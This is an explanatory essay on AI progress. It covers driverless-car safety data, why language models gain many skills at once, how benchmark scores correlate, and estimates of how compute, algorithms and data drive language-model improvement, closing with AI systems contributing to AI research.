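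Recorded driving data help less than their volume suggests, because most miles repeat situations the car already handles. A developer with 1.3 million miles of driving, the largest total in 2016, would have had only a 12% chance of recording at least one instance of a dangerous situation that arises once in 10 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the same situation would have come up about 27 times.

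Engineers can also recreate known accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but the results depend on assumptions about how the people in those crashes would have reacted to a different driver. They also leave out any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

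### Where driverless cars stand in 2026

By September 2026 Waymo's service covered 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Chinese companies, including Baidu, have also run driverless taxis. No car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

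The most detailed safety figures come from Waymo, which has a stake in the results but publishes the underlying data. By June 2026, its cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance on the same kinds of streets would have had about 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had.

Other studies reach broadly similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, over the first 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims, which provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body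 independent of Waymo, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Injury crashes or claims | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | 80% lower | police-reported crashes 55% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% lower | property damage claims 88% lower |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 81% lower | police-reportable crashes 68% lower |
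| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% lower | airbag crashes 82% lower |

The studies' agreement is reassuring, although they cover some of the same miles. Newer cars do not explain the difference, because Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but it counts a different type of crash from IIHS and adjusts the human rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts that few people would take to the police, so the IIHS researchers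 had to judge case by case which crashes from 2021 to 2024 to count. They counted only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes.

The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can avoid running a red light every time, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

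Much less is known about other companies. The federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates for the others, and it considers the reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

These comparisons are with the average of all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. They show that Waymo's cars have passed the middle of the human range on city streets in the places studied. They exclude freeways and include little driving in snow. There are no comparable crash rates for the best human drivers, because no one records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo's cars can also request information from a person at a remote centre in confusing situations.

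### How much of the delay was technical

Most of the delay up to 2020 looks technical rather than legal. Even in Arizona, where the governor invited companies to test in 2015, Waymo took another five years to open its driverless service in Phoenix. Companies had also been free to test with a person at the wheel, and the software was not ready to drive without one.

Regulators have since had a larger effect, partly in response to technical failures. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Cruise had a great deal of money and a founder from the DARPA races, but these were not enough to ensure a reliable system. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more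 often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did.

Commercial limits became more important once Waymo's cars were safe enough to use. For years the company relied on modified Jaguars. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, which is meant to make the service profitable, but only about 300 were in use in August 2026. Expansion also takes preparation. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo intended to map the streets and test with specialist drivers before the planned launch. Unlike a language model, which can reach users in a new country overnight, a taxi company needs cars, depots and permission to operate there.

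Developers now also train simulators on recorded traffic, so that simulated drivers and pedestrians respond to what the car does. Newer models can generate camera views of scenes that no car has recorded, which gives engineers many more rare situations to practise on. Simulation is less useful for measuring how safe a car is, because that depends on how often each situation occurs, and those frequencies still have to be measured on real roads. General models trained on images and text may help a car recognise things that are common on the internet but rare in traffic, such as an escaped zoo animal.

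It is hard to tell from public crash data how much these tools have helped, because Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. The tools do not seem to have been necessary for driving more safely than the average human. Waymo's injury crash rate was already 80% below the human rate over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and it was 82% below over all driverless miles to June 2026. Changes in the cities covered and in how Waymo calculates the human rate could hide some improvement. The growth in scale is clearer, since the June 2026 total is about 38 times the first 7.1 million miles.

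## Language models: one training method, many skills at once

AlphaGo plays Go, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and Waymo's software drives cars, and none of them can do what the others do. Even AlphaZero, which learned three games by the same method, needed a separate network for each. According to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers over the previous two decades usually trained a network for a single task, such as translating English into Swahili, on examples labelled for that task. By contrast, one training method produces a large language model that can translate, write programs, answer exam questions and do much else.

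### How predicting words builds many skills

The first stage of training, called pretraining, resembles autocomplete. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes how it works:

1. The model takes in a text one word at a time.
2. At each point, it gives every possible next word a probability.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts.

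The right answers are in the text itself, so nobody has to label it. ImageNet had required 49,000 workers to check photographs, while the web already contained an enormous amount of writing on almost every subject.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Six intuitions about large language models*, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" because different texts call for different skills. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) gives the example "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". A good model gives "drink" and "study" fairly high probabilities and "aardvark" almost none, which takes some grammar and some knowledge of students. Completing "37 + 45 =" takes arithmetic, and continuing an English sentence followed by the words "in French" takes translation. A model that can solve physics problems will be better at predicting the last line of a worked solution.

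The skills do not all improve at the same rate. In lecture slides, Wei treats overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy on many tasks. One task has a weight of 0.002, so if a model went from always failing at it to always succeeding, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Overall prediction can therefore improve smoothly while individual skills appear at very different times.

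OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one training method could produce many skills. The writer Gwern lists arithmetic, translation, unscrambling anagrams and solving analogies from a college entrance exam among them. GPT-3 had no special training for any of these tasks, and users only had to put some text examples in the prompt.

Pretraining is a very inefficient way to learn any one skill. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Pretraining is still worthwhile because the same training run serves so many purposes.

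The training method also affects what models do badly. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that we can predict where language models will succeed or fail from the problem they were trained to solve. On that view, a model should have more trouble with things that people rarely write down. Developers now train models further after pretraining, including on problems with checkable answers, so not all of a current model's skills come from web text.

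### Scores that rise together

If many skills have a common source, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

Researchers have also used a method from psychology to calculate how much of the variation in a table of test scores a single number for each test-taker can reproduce. For people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It is usually higher for AI models. The table below includes results from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac.

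| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, some of them the same model at different settings | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The choice of tests affects the result. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used tests created since 2023, including some on video and computer use, and found that one number captured only about half the variation in scores.

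Part of the pattern reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's release date. The main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but that factor remained dominant. With only 96 rows of data, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and it may be zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better trained.

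The common factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it captured 92% of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a change.

### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Few models have taken all the same tests, but enough of them overlap to link the whole set. The formula for a model's score on a test is

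score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet formula, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores.

The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, which is assigned a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The formula gives them WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder test with difficulty D = 2.5 and slope α = 4, GPT-4 would score 3% and GPT-5 would score 65%. The same gain in capability would look like slow progress on WinoGrande and a breakthrough on the harder test.

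A single number per model summarizes test results fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results. The fit used no information about dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. A further analysis suggested that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the same method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

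### Expert baselines passed since 2023

Language models passed human experts on the graduate-level science test GPQA about a year after it appeared, and progress in competition mathematics was similarly fast. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the silver-medal standard. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the computation took days. A year later, a general language model from the same company scored 35 points, the gold-medal standard, working from the ordinary text of the problems and finishing within the contestants' time limit.

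Margondai and colleagues consider the Olympiad result especially strong because the problems were new and the organisers certified the score. They are more cautious about a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of a set of difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not look up information or consult colleagues. On GDPval, a set of 1,320 work assignments from 44 occupations, professionals still won just over half of the comparisons with the best 2025 model. The models' results had roughly tripled in a year.

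Knowledge tests favour language models because pretraining covers every field, while each expert knows only one or two well. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that the best model scored 81% on a test of hazardous chemistry, compared with 43% for experts in the field. On the biology version, the scores were 88% and 61%. The post attributes these leads more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science. A model can therefore outscore experts in many subjects at nearly the same time without being a good researcher in any of them.

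### Short tasks and long ones

Exam questions are a small part of what people do at work. To look more broadly, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. They distinguish two ways AI might take over such tasks. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, then move on to longer ones. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually on short and long tasks alike.

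The team selected 6,648 text-based tasks for which a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected about 12,000 examples of these tasks, and five of 41 models attempted each example. Workers with relevant experience judged whether the examples were realistic and rated the results from 1 to 9, giving over 60,000 ratings in all. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

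Success rates fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. When models succeeded at 60% of tasks of a given length, they succeeded at about 53% of tasks that took a person ten times as long. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. The yearly gain was between 8 and 10 percentage points for tasks of every length from five minutes to 24 hours.

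Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, while larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, so size alone does not explain why newer models improved evenly across task lengths. The pattern was fairly similar across occupations, although average success ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on installation and repair tasks, where the study covered only the written part of the work.

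Mertens and colleagues reanalysed data from the independent evaluator METR and found that success fell with task length four times as steeply as in their own data. At that rate, making a task ten times longer would cut success from 60% to about 34%. The most likely reason for the difference is that METR used mainly software and research tasks with definite right answers. A single mistake can ruin such a task, whereas a manager may accept a report with a few weaknesses.

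The survey's design may also have made long tasks easier. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and models answered in no more than 700 words. They did not have to gather documents, edit files or work with other people over several days. The results are good evidence of broad progress in producing written work, but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

### Where progress was uneven

Models can still fail at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

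Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols, possibly because longer reasoning cannot recover a detail the model missed in the image. The 73% figure depends on the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam tests the models' weak points more than everyday use would.

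A second test supports the finding about vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly, even with three tries at each. A wrong answer does not by itself show whether the model misread the image or made some other mistake.

A single common scale also cannot rank people and models together correctly, because most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and score close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The *Four-Axis* index therefore uses four skills. On abstract puzzles, it placed the best models of August 2026 below human experts. If the trend continues, models will match those experts in spring 2027.

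### One cause, or tests written at the edge

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same test scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers improve many at once because their customers want all of them.

Differences between companies are some evidence for the contingent world. After the common factor, the next pattern in Epoch AI's data was that some models tended to do well at operating computers and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, which did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar profile, but they used largely the same data. Epoch AI considers the pattern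 weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every skill improved without it.

The way people write tests could also make crossings look simultaneous. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, reports that models already scored above 90% on popular tests. The exam's developers therefore tried every new expert-level academic question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. As a result, the best of three well-known models scored only 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

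Suppose researchers always write tests on which the best current models score 10%. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/α units of capability, where α is the test's slope. At 0.55 units a year, that is two years for a test with a slope of 4 and eight years for one with a slope of 1. If most new tests have slopes near 4, models will reach 90% on most of them about two years after they appear, whatever the subject.

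The job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied provide a partial check, because nobody chose them for being too hard for current models. The models' success rate still rose across nearly all occupations, so the joint improvement is not just a product of how people write tests. But it rose by at most 10 points a year, while GPQA scores rose by 49 points in one year. The comparison is imperfect, since the survey relied on workers' judgement and favoured tasks suited to language models, but it suggests that tests written to be hard for current models exaggerate the speed of progress more than its breadth.

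Pretraining is the most plausible common cause of that breadth, since GPT-3 already had many skills before developers worked on them one by one. Its contribution to more recent crossings is harder to isolate. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that developers have not trained for and checking whether the scores still follow the common factor. Such a skill is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

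## Language models: compute, shared methods and company secrets

Pretraining may explain why a language model's skills improve together, but it doesn't explain how quickly they improve. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers also changed the networks, the training methods and the training text in that time. Estimates of the gain from better algorithms range from less than tenfold to 22,000-fold, depending largely on how much compute the comparison assumes.

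### Progress as a remainder

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% costs 0.7 and one of 10% costs 2.3, and the loss is the average over many tokens. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to results. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D.

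If a newer model has a lower loss than its size and data would predict, the usual method credits the difference to algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the first large estimate of this kind. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The calculation has three steps:

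1. Fit the scaling law to all the models at once, with one addition: every year, a parameter and a token each become worth a fixed percentage more.
2. Work out how long the value of a parameter takes to double, and how long the value of a token takes.
3. Add the two rates, since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If the value of parameters doubled every 24 months and that of tokens every 12, the same compute would do twice as much every 8 months.

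Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, halving every 14.3 months would make training about 190 times more efficient, and halving every 4.5 months would make it 17 million times more efficient. They put the total gain at about 22,000 times, which corresponds to halving every seven and a half months. They never observed a gain that large directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023.

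Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. This growth and the algorithmic gains together multiplied effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in actual compute accounts for 58% of that increase. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to attribute the improvement in loss from one model to another. They attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models and datasets, and 95% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2.

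Whitfill's point about selection bias, that developers choose a project's size after seeing how good their algorithms are, applies to this estimate. One comparison suggests that the estimate is too high. The yearly gain in data efficiency is the improvement that comes with time divided by β, the improvement that comes with more data. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression by Ho and colleagues. Dividing by a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

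Selection could produce such a low value if companies with better algorithms collected less text, because more text would then seem to help less than it does. But Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. The full correction also looks too large. Slowing the whole estimated rate ninefold would reduce the gain over nine years from 22,000-fold to about threefold, but direct experiments have since found larger gains even in tiny models.

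### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues ran those experiments on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
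| A newer method of adjusting the network (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of telling the network where each token stands | 1.44 times |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 times |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 times |

They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that led the field before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer uses attention to relate every token to the ones before it. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the change of network, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain in efficiency from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

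The shortfall was also large when the team reversed four refinements made since the first transformers. Based on their separate gains, the four should have been worth a factor of 3.55 together, but they were worth only 1.33. A likely reason is that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting one old part into a new design can do more damage than it did in the old design, where the other parts suited it.

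Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. Mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only some of their parts for each token, may double efficiency. Better-chosen text may add a factor of up to 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6. Multiplied together with the 7.9, these factors give a small-scale gain of about 76. The earlier study's figure of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

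### Gains that grow with the budget

Scale-dependent improvements could close most of that gap. To look for them, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above 1.9 in a transformer but only 14% in an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

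The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and the gap grew to 29 times at a lower level. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77. The early transformer, without the later refinements, had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, so those refinements seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

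The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of it into size. With ten times the compute, a developer was to train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. Kaplan's rule came from small models, where it makes little difference which rule a developer follows, but its disadvantage grows with model size.

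Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these relationships to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Gains of this kind multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm of the gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 times | 0.57 | 16% |
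| Other improvements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 times | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the total of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. That total is about a sixth of 22,000. Better text, which the table leaves out, could account for part of the difference.

These figures are extrapolated to a 2023 budget tens of thousands of times larger than any of the team's training runs, and the effect of a small error in an exponent grows over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, which includes the earlier estimate. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain at both ends of that range.

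A less visible weakness is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might improve faster with compute than it did here. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was unsuited to transformers, until a later study found settings that removed most of its disadvantage. It is also unclear which developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the estimated gain of a factor of 3.7 assumes that they all did.

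If the result is roughly right, the same inventions helped large companies far more than small laboratories. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain from better algorithms since 2012 might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. At the budgets of leading developers, the gain is thousands-fold.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. If a company used the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only trained it with more compute, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. They would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, with no improvement from year to year.

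### Did compute choose the algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress. If the best improvements help only at large scale, developers need large machines to discover them as well as to benefit from them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers the rival reading that increasingly powerful computers led researchers to these methods. A laboratory whose budget grows fourfold every year has little reason to look for a method that works best on a fixed budget. It has even less reason to look for one that needs a million times its compute, because it could not test that method. Chess programmers likewise wrote their engines for the computers available at the time.

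The two readings lead to different forecasts. If large-scale methods are the only ones that exist, progress will slow when compute stops growing. If researchers follow incentives, a shortage of compute would lead them to work on methods that get more from small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past data can hardly distinguish the two, because compute has grown throughout the period.

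One result suggests that efficiency can keep improving at a fixed scale. According to the same paper, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The target stayed the same, so larger training budgets cannot explain the gain. But training time also falls when engineers make the same operations run faster, a speedup that Gundlach's count of operations would not include. Many people have also worked on making this task faster, and their techniques may not work on other models.

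Direct comparisons between more recent models are inconclusive. In later work that put models and tests on a single scale, Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rose each year with training compute held fixed. Their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, while the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about one unit. They had too few comparisons at different compute budgets to check whether algorithms improved faster at larger ones.

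### Leaders, followers and company secrets

All of these estimates treat the field as if everyone had the same methods in a given year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated what the whole field had learned from what individual companies kept to themselves. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their formula is

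ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 · log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

where y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, the developer term is the same for all of a company's models, and the last term is whatever remains.

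Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result turns it into a multiple of compute. The term for the latest period is 0.69 higher than for the earliest, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. That averages roughly 3.5-fold a year, but progress was uneven. The estimate for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was already slightly higher than for the latest.

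Developers differed even more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for release period.

The table breaks two changes into their parts. The middle column shows the change in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The last column shows the change in the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

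| Contribution to the log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score at the frontier rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew 5,000-fold. The extra compute alone would have raised the score to about 89%, but GPT-4.5 fell short because it was less efficient than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

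For small models, by contrast, compute fell 50-fold with no loss of performance, and company methods and shared progress contributed about equally. The fall was close to 8,000-fold when the comparison also included small developers. A company therefore needs a very large budget to build the best model in the world, but it can match an older model for much less.

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so the figure comes from a website that estimates the size of private models. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model would look less inefficient. Compute remained the main factor when the team removed all 16 models with such estimates, but that also removed many of the models at the frontier.

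The evidence of secret methods at the best-known companies is also weaker than the range of 60 suggests. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that these companies may have had no advantage over small developers at a given level of compute. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest advantages. The team counts the use of larger "teacher" models as one of a company's methods. A small model that learns from a larger one benefits from the compute used for its teacher, but the formula counts only the small model's own compute.

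Algorithms still matter, despite the large share attributed to compute. By late 2022 nearly every developer used transformers, so the regression cannot measure the benefit of switching to them. It measures how much extra compute helped companies that already had a design able to use it. If LSTMs had remained the best design, the same spending would have improved performance less.

### Better text and further training

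Calling all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic" also hides the contribution of data. Ho and colleagues point out that they cannot tell with their method whether a network learns more from each page or its developer chose better pages. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* that the label is misleading for this reason.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of model design and training data separately. They compared designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and training collections from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough votes on Reddit. The newest drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data mattered more than better designs, although Patel and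 Han call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

Other evidence on data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which one new collection made training ten times as efficient, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Such comparisons are difficult because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so a collection of encyclopedia articles will seem excellent if the test also consists of encyclopedia articles.

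The studies also cover little of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho's estimate covers only pretraining. Gundlach's experiments cover methods only up to 2023, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten models trained to reason at length because they had no figures for the compute those models use when answering. When they added the ten back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would, though reasoning models use much more compute per answer.

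Estimates for the whole process therefore tend to be higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a threefold yearly gain for pretraining alone, and 3.5-fold and tenfold gains when post-training is included. According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), relaxing some of the assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Agreement between estimates can also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that give halving times of six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, which falls for different reasons. For example, a company can train a small model to imitate a large one and serve the small one cheaply, without making the large one any cheaper to train.

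### AI as research labour

Better methods come from research, which needs its own staff and computers. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper also cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. The regressions count only the compute used to train the finished model, so they omit the experiments used to develop it.

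AI systems now do part of this research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on progress is harder to measure than the compute used. In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run.

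The most direct evidence from inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

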